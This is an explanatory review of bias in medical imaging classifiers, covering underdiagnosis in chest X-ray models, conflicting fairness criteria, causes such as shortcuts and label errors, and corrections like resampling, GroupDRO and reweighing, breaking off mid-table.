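# Reducing subgroup disparities in medical classifiers: resampling, group-robust training, adversarial debiasing and recalibration compared

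## Subgroup disparities in medical classifiers and the three stages of correction

A medical classifier is a computer model that uses a patient's data, such as an X-ray image or a health record, to estimate whether the patient has a given disease. Developers train it on thousands of past cases with known diagnoses and usually judge it by its average performance. A good average can hide a subgroup disparity, in which the model misses disease or raises false alarms more often in one subgroup than in another. A subgroup is any set of patients who share a sensitive attribute, such as age band, sex or race, or a combination of attributes. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce these disparities, by changing the training data, the training procedure, or only the output of the finished model.

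In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and pooled (707,626 images in total), and measured how often each network labelled an ill patient healthy. In the one collection with records of race and insurance, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The error rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the network missed illness in Hispanic women more often than in white women. The researchers focused on this error because, in triage, a patient marked healthy goes to the back of the queue, while a patient given the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may notice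 the mistake.

The networks predicted a label called "no finding", and the researchers counted false positives for that label, which are ill patients declared well. They also counted well patients declared ill, and found that the groups with the most missed disease tended to have the fewest false alarms. They took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since a model that was merely noisier for some groups would make more errors of both kinds in those groups. The same pattern appears when one group's scores are lower than another's and both groups have the same cut-off.

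Two of the three collections recur throughout the research on corrections. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) presents 377,110 images from 65,379 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, dated 2011 to 2016. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, dated 2002 to 2017, and introduces a program that extracts 14 labels from the radiologists' reports.

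Newer kinds of model still show the disparity. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which is trained on X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, on the findings highlighted in the paper, but its gaps between subgroups were wider than theirs, although the sample is small to divide by age, sex and race. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR dataset, the model again missed illness more often in women, Black patients and adults under 40, and its miss rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

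How much of this the model causes is disputed. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the data cannot show whether the 2021 models were fair. Healthy X-rays are more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 7% of White women over 40 have no finding, against 15% of those under 40, and for Black women the figures are 9% and 21%. With differences like these, a single cut-off will give unequal error rates even if the link between image and disease is the same in every group. The labels are also doubtful. When checked against radiologists, the automatic "no finding" label had an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness, with 1 as perfect) of only 0.76. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, the test labels would contain the same error as the training labels, so a model that had learned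 the doctors' bias could look fair and an unbiased one could look biased.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already conceded that their labels might carry clinical bias, and they hold that unequal miss rates disadvantage a group even when they result from lower prevalence. Both positions are compatible. A patient sent home ill suffers the same harm whatever caused the unequal miss rates, but the cause determines which correction can work.

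### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, and patients who score at or above a chosen threshold count as positive. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize the F1 score. Two rates describe the effect of a threshold. The true positive rate, called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computer science, is the share of ill patients the model flags as ill. The false positive rate is the share of well patients it flags as ill. Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates and never lowers either.

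In a hypothetical example, group A has 8,000 patients, of whom 20% are ill, and group B has 2,000, of whom 10% are ill. At a shared threshold, the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in A, and rates of 60% and 5% in B. It misses 320 of A's 1,600 ill patients and 80 of B's 200. Its overall accuracy of 88.7% (8,870 of 10,000 patients classified correctly) does not show that an ill patient in B is twice as likely to be missed as one in A.

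Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to prevent this. It adjusts the model to minimise the average loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, over all training cases. If the training set has the same make-up as the example, that average is 0.8 times A's average loss plus 0.2 times B's, so an improvement for A counts four times as much as an equal improvement for B. Most comparisons use ERM as the baseline.

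The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random well one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not depend on a threshold. A gap in error rates between groups can have two sources. The model may rank patients in one group less well, which lowers that group's AUROC and requires a better model. Or it may rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group lower scores, so that a shared threshold corresponds to different points on the two ROC curves. Changing the threshold for that group is then enough to correct the gap.

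Recent evidence suggests that racial disparities in chest X-ray classifiers come mainly from the decision threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 classifiers from nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and compared race groups within one hospital at a time. AUROC did not differ significantly between race groups in any of the models at either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. Across the models, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 images without the finding on MIMIC-CXR and 6 on CheXpert. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as group B does in the example.

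On MIMIC-CXR, however, the typical test could detect only AUROC differences above roughly 0.08, so smaller differences in ranking may well exist. The results for age also differ from those for race. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, and no choice of threshold will remove those differences.

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) explains another limitation of comparing AUROCs between groups. A group's AUROC measures how often the model ranks the group's ill members above its own well members. It doesn't measure how often an ill patient in group B ranks above a well patient in group A, which matters when the groups share a waiting list.

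### Fairness criteria and why they conflict

A fairness criterion specifies which quantity should be equal across subgroups. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the rate that matters most to be equal, which in screening is normally the true positive rate. The threshold-free version of equalised odds is stricter because it requires identical ROC curves.

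Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. In the example, it flags 24% of A and 10.5% of B. Flagging 24% of B would mean flagging 480 people, of whom at most 200 are ill, so even a perfect model would raise at least 280 false alarms. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which optimising for this criterion kept models from using relevant clinical characteristics and lowered performance for all groups. There is little reason to use the criterion when a disease really is rarer in one group.

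A model is calibrated within subgroups if its scores match the rate of illness in each subgroup. For example, among patients who receive a score of 0.3, 30% should be ill in every subgroup. A related measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients flagged at a fixed threshold who are ill. Equal PPV across groups is called predictive parity.

Each of these sounds like a reasonable thing to ask for. Suppose, then, that a correction gives B the same two rates as A, 80% and 10%, so that equalised odds holds exactly. The model now finds 160 of B's 200 ill patients, up from 120, and raises 180 false alarms, up from 90. In A a positive result is right 66.7% of the time (1,280 of 1,920 flagged patients). In B it is right 47.1% of the time (160 of 340). The error rates match, and yet a doctor should read the same positive result differently in the two groups. Prevalence, written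 p, is the reason:

PPV = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With both fixed, a lower p leaves fewer ill patients among the flagged.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked from the same relation, solved for the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but differ in prevalence, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the classifier makes no false alarms. At a true positive rate of 80%, B's false positive rate would have to fall to 4.4% for its PPV to match A's. Equal opportunity and predictive parity are therefore compatible if the model ranks B's patients well enough to reach that rate, but equal false positive rates cannot be achieved as well. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants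 on their risk of reoffending. Recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a score with equal predictive value could not also have equal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores for ill people in both groups, and equal average scores for well people in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect.

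The example shows why. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal that group's prevalence. If the ill average a score of s and the well average a score of w in both groups, then group A requires 0.2s + 0.8w = 0.2, which gives w = (1 − s)/4, and group B requires 0.1s + 0.9w = 0.1, which gives w = (1 − s)/9. Both equations hold only when s = 1 and w = 0, which means every ill patient scores 1 and every well patient scores 0. Coming close to all three conditions provably requires coming close to one of the two exceptions. The result holds for any way of computing the score, so no correction method avoids it.

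Even the direction of a disparity can depend on the criterion. In the original example, the model misses a larger share of B's ill patients, but a clean result is slightly more reliable in B because 4.5% of the patients it clears there are ill, compared with 5.3% in A. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their X-ray data. The model missed disease more often in women and younger patients, but these patients tended to be less likely than others to be ill after a "no finding" result. The researchers attribute this to differences in prevalence.

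A developer therefore has to choose between equal opportunity and calibration, and the best guide is how the model will be used. If the model's output determines who sees a doctor and who waits, missed disease is the main harm, so equal opportunity is the natural criterion. If a clinician reads the score as a risk and weighs treatment against it, calibration matters more because, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain, a score that stands for different risks in two groups gives its users an incentive to treat the groups differently.

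### Closing a gap by levelling down

All of these criteria except calibration compare groups with one another, so a model can satisfy them by performing equally badly for each group as well as by performing equally well. For example, we can raise the original model's threshold for group A alone until, we assume, the group's true positive rate falls to 60% and its false positive rate to 4%. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 60%, so equal opportunity holds, and overall accuracy rises from 88.7% to 89.3%. A report that gave only the gap and the accuracy would show improvement in both. Yet the model misses 320 more ill patients, all of them in A, and nobody in B is better off.

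| Version of the model | Rates in A (true / false positive) | Rates in B (true / false positive) | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 10% | 60% / 5% | 400 | 730 | 88.7% |
| B brought to A's rates | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% | 360 | 820 | 88.2% |
| A's threshold raised | 60% / 4% | 60% / 5% | 720 | 346 | 89.3% |
| Nobody flagged | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1,800 | 0 | 82.0% |

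*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a better-served group worse off purely to close a gap, with no gain for the other group. It gives the example of an imaginary lung cancer screening system that underestimates risk in Black patients. A developer can reclassify uncertain Black patients from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. A gap may remain when no further increase in unnecessary scans is tolerable. The developer can still close it by moving uncertain white patients from high risk to low risk, but some of them will then go without follow-up for a cancer the system would otherwise have caught.

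No developer would set out to do this. According to the paper, it happens because a parity criterion requires two rates to be equal but doesn't specify their value. Developers then choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion, and the changes that reduce accuracy least are reversals of low-confidence predictions in both groups, from negative to positive in one and from positive to negative in the other. In the table, selecting for accuracy likewise favours raising A's threshold over improving B, because well patients far outnumber ill ones and a stricter threshold spares many of them a false alarm. It avoids 384 false alarms but misses 320 more cases, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few clinicians would accept.

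The last row is the extreme case. A model that flags nobody has equal rates in every group and, when disease is rare, fairly high accuracy. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on classifiers for small medical datasets, notes that such constant classifiers satisfy equal opportunity trivially. Real corrections seldom go that far, but they can do milder damage. Pfohl and colleagues found that penalising differences between groups during training worsened several performance measures within nearly all groups.

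One alternative is to focus on the subgroup the model serves worst. Its performance is called worst-group performance, and minimax fairness means making that performance as good as possible. In the table, the worst-group true positive rate is 60% for the original model, 80% once B improves, and 60% after levelling down, so harming A does not improve the measure. Minimax fairness still permits that harm as long as A stays no worse off than B. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out a stricter version, devised for individuals and inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. It accepts an arrangement only if nobody can gain without harming someone who is no better off than they are. Applied to groups, this rules out the levelled-down model, since A could return to 80% without harming B.

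Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor that every group must reach, for example a true positive rate of at least 75%. Under this rule the original model fails because of B, the levelled-down model fails for both groups, and only the model in the second row passes. Improving B also produces 90 more false alarms for 40 more patients found, but a hospital can see that trade-off and debate it. *OxEnsemble* likewise treats minimum rates as often the more suitable goal in medicine. Whichever goal a developer adopts, they have to report each group's rates separately, because the gap alone does not distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

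### Before, during and after training

Reviews of the field sort corrections by the point at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing changes what happens to a trained model's output. The main methods are these:

- **Resampling** (pre-processing) repeats, synthesises or discards training cases so that each subgroup has the desired share.
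- **Reweighting** (pre-processing) keeps every case but lets some count for more in the average loss.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation**, or GroupDRO (in-processing), keeps shifting training weight to the subgroup with the highest loss.
- **Adversarial debiasing** (in-processing) trains the model so that a second network cannot read the sensitive attribute from its internal features or its scores.
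- **Penalties on group differences** (in-processing) add a term to the loss that grows with the gap between subgroups.
- **Recalibration** (post-processing) remaps the scores separately in each subgroup until they match observed risk.
- **Group-specific thresholds** (post-processing) give each subgroup its own cut-off.

Authors divide the three stages differently. Xu and colleagues place resampling and reweighting under pre-processing, and most authors agree. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) also lists resampling there, but it counts presenting the data in a structured way to avoid sampling bias as in-processing. This is defensible, because a developer can leave the dataset untouched and have the training program draw equal numbers from each subgroup in every batch. Whether that changes the data or the training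 is largely a matter of preference. Some authors therefore class resampling as in-processing, so a conclusion about "in-processing methods" may or may not cover it.

Withholding the sensitive attribute from the model is simpler than any of these approaches, but it does not work well because other variables carry the same information. The networks of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues received only images and still showed the disparities. Yang and colleagues recovered sex from CheXzero's internal features with an AUROC of 0.92 and identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, although radiologists looking at the same X-rays did barely better than chance on race.

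The stage also determines who can apply a correction and what they need to know. According to Ferrara, pre-processing works with any type of model but can destroy useful patterns in the data, while in-processing offers the best balance between accuracy and fairness in most cases but is tied to a particular model design. Both require access to the training process, which a hospital that buys a finished product does not have. Post-processing needs only the model's scores and local cases with known outcomes. However, group-specific thresholds and subgroup recalibration also require each patient's subgroup at the time of use, and X-ray files do not always include a reliable record of race. Resampling, reweighting and GroupDRO need subgroup information only during training.

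## Finding the cause of a disparity and choosing the subgroups

Before choosing a correction, a developer needs to know why the model does worse in one subgroup, because at least five causes can produce much the same gap. The training set may contain too few of the group's cases. The disease may be rarer or more common in the group. The group's labels may be wrong more often. The model may rely on a shortcut (a correlation in the training data that predicts the label but has no clinical basis) that works better in one group than in another. Or the disease may be harder to detect in that group.

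| Cause | Check | What can help | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Retrain with more and more of the group's cases and see whether performance keeps rising | More cases from the group; to a lesser extent, resampling or reweighting | Thresholds and recalibration, which leave the ranking within the group as it was |
| Different prevalence | Compare prevalence, AUROC and calibration by group | Group-specific thresholds; resampling, if data collection created the difference | More data collected in the same way |
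| Label errors | Ask experts to relabel a sample from each group; compare scores with other outcomes | Better labels, or a different outcome to predict | Any method that trains and tests on the same faulty labels |
| Shortcut | Test separately on patients with and without the suspected feature | Balancing the feature against the diagnosis; removing it from the image | Balancing sexes or races alone; thresholds |
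| Harder detection | See whether performance levels off below the other group's, even with plentiful cases | Another measurement, such as an extra view or test | Reweighting; adversarial debiasing |

Several of these checks come from Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, who warn that none of them comes with a guarantee. They split a model's expected squared error in a group into three parts:

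expected error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the distance between the model's average prediction and the best possible one. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training sample to another. Irreducible error remains even for a perfect model with unlimited data, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Too few cases can raise bias and variance but never irreducible error. The test in the table is therefore to add cases and watch the curve. If performance in the group stops improving while it is still behind, more data of the same kind will not close the gap.

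Differences in prevalence mostly affect error rates at a shared threshold. If each group's scores match its observed risk and the AUROCs are similar, prevalence is the likely explanation, though other differences between the groups can produce a similar pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues recount that some differences in error rates shrank after one team resampled its test sets to balance race, age and prevalence. Another researcher reduced an underdiagnosis gap between race groups by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which suggests that part of the gap came from how staff took the images.

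Disease can be harder to detect in some groups for physical reasons. Petersen and colleagues mention obese patients, whose ultrasound images are poorer, and older patients, whose other illnesses make detection harder. Forcing equal error rates in such cases means making the model worse for the group it serves better. Adversarial debiasing has a related problem. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that making the model's internal features look alike in both groups requires erasing real differences between them.

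These causes are easy to confuse. Researchers found that X-ray models detected pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it) less well in women than in men, even after training on women alone. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced much of this gap to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A year earlier, Petersen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, had taken the gap as a sign that the task is harder in women, and suggested that breast tissue obscures the lungs.

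A chest drain in an X-ray usually means that a clinician has already diagnosed pneumothorax, so a classifier can use the drain as a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. Olesen and colleagues found that 49.5% of men with pneumothorax in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health had a drain, against 42.8% of women, so the shortcut helped detect a larger share of cases in men. In CheXpert, the sexes differed among patients without pneumothorax (23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had drains), for whom a drain can lead to a false positive. When the researchers equalised drains between the sexes in the CheXpert test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant. Well-classified and badly classified patients also differed in their other illnesses, but the team did not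 test separately whether this explained the disparity.

They found the drains by slice discovery, which searches for groups that nobody has recorded. A program clusters the images by the model's internal features and ranks the clusters by prediction error, and a person then works out what the images in the worst cluster have in common. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the common feature was ECG wires. Among patients without the condition, wires appeared in 95% of the images sampled from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) finds that groups discovered by such methods differ more in performance than the usual demographic groups.

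### Every correction assumes a cause

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a more formal account. They divide the content of an image into features that the disease produces, X_Z, and features that group membership produces, X_A. A dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label y once the disease features are known:

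p(y | X_Z) = p(y | X_Z, X_A)

Group membership can break this equality in three ways. In a presentation disparity, it affects how the disease looks. In a prevalence disparity, it affects how common the disease is in the data. In an annotation disparity, it affects how people or programs assign the label. The account deliberately leaves out the problem of too few cases, since it concerns what a perfect learner would learn from the dataset. A shortcut such as a chest drain counts as a prevalence disparity if the subgroups are patients with and without a drain.

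An expert then has to judge whether each causal path is fair, meaning that the model should use it, or unfair. A rough test is whether the path would still exist in an unbiased clinic. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two prevalence disparities. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so a model that classifies brain scans should use signs of age. In a set of skin images, disease may be more common in one racial group only because its members have worse access to a dermatologist and fewer of them are included in the data. Adversarial debiasing could help with the skin images, but it would remove useful clinical information from the brain scans. The two datasets have the same statistical pattern, so a developer cannot determine from the data alone which situation applies.

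The title plays on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no model can do best in every possible setting. Jones and Glocker claim that, for any training set, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the data equally well, so that the same correction is right under one and wrong under another. Every mitigation method and fairness measure therefore assumes a causal structure, whether or not the developer has stated it. Ruling out some of these explanations requires information beyond the original data, such as clinical knowledge, a relabelled sample or a new measurement.

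Even simple balancing depends on such an assumption. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024), networks classified handwritten digits that carried a strip of coloured noise, and the colour largely matched the answer. On test images where colour and answer were unrelated, worst-group accuracy was 38%. Balancing the training data so that each colour appeared equally often with each answer raised it to 84%. When a second feature also tracked the answer and the researchers balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was 56%. When the colour depended on both the answer and a hidden factor, it was 0% even after balancing.

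### Auditing the labels

All the checks that measure performance rely on the test labels. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) examined the "No Finding" label behind the underdiagnosis findings. A radiologist reviewed 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the automatic labeller had marked "No Finding", roughly 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity, and judged that only 64.1% described a normal X-ray. Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, although a difference of several points could go undetected in samples of this size. It did differ by age, with the worst labels for patients over 80 and the best for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on the oldest patients.

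The radiologist saw only the reports, so the audit measures how well the program read them and cannot reveal a finding that the original doctor missed. The low figure is probably not unique to Boston, since the automatic "No Finding" label was right 70% of the time when two radiologists reviewed 1,000 reports for *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*.

Fixing a test set with labels like these requires better labels, not a different training method. Suppose a perfect classifier is tested on 1,000 patients labelled "No Finding", of whom 641 are healthy. It correctly flags the other 359, but all of them count as false positives. If, hypothetically, the label were right for 75% of young patients and 55% of old ones, the perfect classifier would appear to have false positive rates of 25% and 45%, a 20-point gap caused entirely by label errors. A developer who retrained the model to close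 that gap would make it worse, even though its test results would improve.

The effect of label errors on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. If errors are random within a group, Petersen and colleagues explain, the model may still learn the right rule and merely look worse than it is. If they are systematic, like the underdiagnosis that Bernhardt and colleagues warned of, the model learns the wrong rule. Unequal testing is one source of systematic errors, since an ill patient who isn't tested may be recorded as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) shows, in theory and in simulation, that unequal testing can create performance gaps when the groups also differ in their underlying risk.

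To measure the damage from label errors, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, then trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the clean ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a network had trouble telling the two groups apart, as with sex in retinal photographs (AUROC 0.64). A model that cannot identify the group has to apply one rule to everyone, and the correct labels outweigh the false ones. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to distinguish. Models trained on chest X-rays are among the most vulnerable, because networks can identify a patient's sex from these images with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

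Agreement between doctors is weak evidence that labels are sound. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' disagreement on chest X-rays was not concentrated in any subgroup, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of its model's disparities. This is evidence against random errors, but radiologists who all underdiagnose the same group will still agree. A better check for shared errors uses an outcome that the doctors' reading did not determine. Zhang and colleagues tried this with deaths in hospital and length of stay. Patients with the same "No Finding" score should fare about equally well whatever their group, but some of these outcomes differed between groups, notably by age. The researchers could not tell whether faulty labels or differences in care were responsible.

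### A simulation with a planted cause

With real images, nobody knows for certain which cause produced a disparity. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by generating 2,002 artificial brain MRI scans. The "disease" was a slight deformation of the left insular cortex. A second deformation, with no medical meaning, marked membership of a subgroup. It appeared in 70% of the ill brains and 30% of the well ones, so a network could use it as a shortcut. The team made three versions of the same brains, with the same subgroups: one without the marker, one with the marker next to the diseased region, and one with it on the opposite side of the brain.

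The study compared ordinary training with three corrections. Reweighing gives more weight to the rarer combinations, here diseased brains without the marker and healthy brains with it. Unlearning, which is related to adversarial debiasing, retrains the network until a classifier can no longer recover the subgroup from the network's internal features. Group models start with shared training, then train separately on each subgroup. The table gives the true positive rate in the marked subgroup first, then in the other.

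| Method | No marker | Marker near the disease | Marker far from the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.4% / 86.5% | 93.9% / 73.5% | 89.6% / 73.2% |
| Reweighing | 84.8% / 85.6% | 84.3% / 84.7% | 85.4% / 87.1% |
| Unlearning | 79.7% / 81.2% | 92.7% / 81.5% | 86.2% / 82.7% |
| Group models | 93.4% / 70.6% | 92.7% / 72.1% | 92.7% / 72.9% |

Reweighing removed the gap almost completely. With the marker near the disease, it lowered overall accuracy from 87.7% to 84.3%, about the level that ordinary training reached on data without a marker, so the lost accuracy had come from using the marker as a shortcut. After unlearning, the network could identify the subgroup no better than chance, but a gap of 11 points remained. Stanley and colleagues suspect that the network represented the marker and the disease too similarly for unlearning to remove one and keep the other. On the data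 without a marker, unlearning lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3% and made results vary widely between training runs.

The group models produced a gap of about 23 points even in data with no planted bias. Without the marker, the two subgroups' brains did not differ systematically, but 70% of one subgroup was ill and only 30% of the other. Each model was trained only on its own subgroup and learned its base rate, so the first was more likely to predict "ill" and the second "well". False positive rates differed in the same direction, at 25.6% and 6.9%. Both models were more accurate than the shared one, because the test set had the same proportions and membership was a real clue to disease. If those proportions also held in the clinic, this would be an ordinary prevalence difference. If they came from the way the dataset was assembled, the group models would be basing every diagnosis partly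 on a sampling artefact.

The simulated disparity had a single cause, and the researchers gave each method the correct subgroups. Reweighing may perform much worse when the data contain several biases or the developer chooses the wrong subgroups.

### Choosing the subgroups

In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how bias mitigation performs when the subgroups are poorly chosen. They modelled their experiments on the chest drain case. In their CheXpert version, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the shortcut was a pacemaker, and the visible disparity was between the sexes. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. They built the same structure into datasets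 of handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

With ordinary training, the model learned the shortcut. On CheXpert, its accuracy was 89.8% on validation images that contained the shortcut and 65.9% on the test images. The validation data also showed a gap of 11.6 points between the sexes, so a developer might well have balanced the sexes or applied GroupDRO with sex as the group.

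The researchers applied four methods: resampling, GroupDRO, a network with a separate output layer for each group, and a network that removes group information from its internal features. They varied only the groups, which they defined by sex, shortcut, diagnosis, combinations of these, or at random, sometimes with deliberate errors. Grouping by the attribute with the visible gap (sex in the X-ray data) lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The next table averages the results for resampling and GroupDRO. Both columns compare the groups with the visible gap.

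| Groups used for the correction | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Visible-gap attribute (such as sex) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut × diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut × diagnosis × visible-gap attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Resampling by sex changed nothing because the training set already held equal numbers of each sex, and the pacemaker shortcut still matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of images. Even if GroupDRO had put all its weight on the sex with the weaker link, the match would still have been 80%. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis lets a method raise the weight of the exceptions, such as patients with an effusion and no pacemaker, from an eighth of the training total to half. Four-fifths of those exceptions come from one sex, so adding sex to the grouping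 helps a little more. The researchers calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the unbiased test data, and this closeness correlated strongly with performance (0.73 to 0.97).

The evidence that a good grouping helps is stronger than the evidence that a bad one harms. In the table, the losses from grouping by the visible-gap attribute are smaller than the variation between training runs. The shortcut groupings raised worst-group accuracy by about three times that variation or more, but changed the accuracy gap by only about as much as the variation. Some individual losses were still substantial. Removing group information from the features lowered AUROC by up to 0.14 on the digits when the groups were wrong. Alloula and colleagues advise against correcting for groups whose connection with the cause is unknown.

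How finely and how accurately developers record the groups matters less. Splitting the groups further made no significant difference. Resampling and GroupDRO tolerated errors in up to about 10% of the group labels, and still beat ordinary training when half the labels were wrong. Both methods do need someone to have recorded the shortcut, which is a harder requirement to meet because few hospitals note which X-rays show a pacemaker. The experiments also cover only disparities caused by shortcuts. If a model does badly on women because it was trained on too few of them, sex may be the right grouping.

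### Cardiac MRI: investigating the cause first

One example comes from heart segmentation, in which a model outlines the heart's chambers and muscle rather than classifying the image. Networks trained mostly on White people outline Black people's hearts less accurately. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in scans of 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank volunteers, matched by age and sex. A network could tell the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy from the whole image and 91.3% with the heart blurred out, but only 55.4%, close to guessing, from an image cropped to the heart. Most of the difference therefore lay outside the heart, in features such as the fat under the skin and imaging artefacts. Cropping the scans before training narrowed the segmentation gap but did not close it.

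The follow-up, *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025), combined cropping with standard corrections. The training set was deliberately very imbalanced, with 4,221 White people and 15 Black people. The score was the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's and equals 1 for a perfect match. Ordinary training gave median scores of 0.896 for White people and 0.846 for Black people. Cropping alone, guided by the experts' outlines, raised these to 0.917 and 0.888. Oversampling the 15 Black people, without cropping, almost closed the gap (0.894 and 0.891), while reweighing slightly lowered both groups' scores.

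Experts' outlines are not available for new patients, so the team also built a version in which one network finds the heart and a second outlines it in the cropped image. They tried it on 84 patients at a London hospital, where ordinary training had scored 0.886 for White and 0.879 for Black patients. Oversampling alone did not help there, but combining it with automatic cropping raised the scores to 0.928 and 0.920. The gap between the groups was already small and stayed about the same, so the benefit was better outlines for both.

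## Resampling and reweighting the training data

Resampling and reweighting take little computation and work with almost any model, but they add no new patients. In the heart study, oversampling repeated the same 15 Black volunteers. A developer has to decide whether to balance by group, label or both, and whether to repeat cases, discard them, weight them or generate artificial ones.

### Balancing by group, by label or by both

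The running example has 8,000 patients in group A, 20% of them ill, and 2,000 in group B, 10% of them ill. Balancing by group gives each patient in B a weight of 2.5 and each patient in A a weight of 0.625, so that both groups contribute equally to the loss. Prevalence within each group stays the same. Balancing by label gives each ill patient a weight of 2.78 and each well patient a weight of 0.61, so that ill patients make up half of the weighted total. Weighted prevalence is still lower in B (34%) than in A (53%).

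Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe reweighing, the method that nearly closed the gap in the simulated brain scans. It removes the link between group and label by giving a patient in group g with label y the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Each patient's weight is the share of patients who would have the same group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have them. For ill patients in B, the weight is 0.2 × 0.18 / 0.02 = 1.80.

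| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 1,600 | 0.90 | 1,440 |
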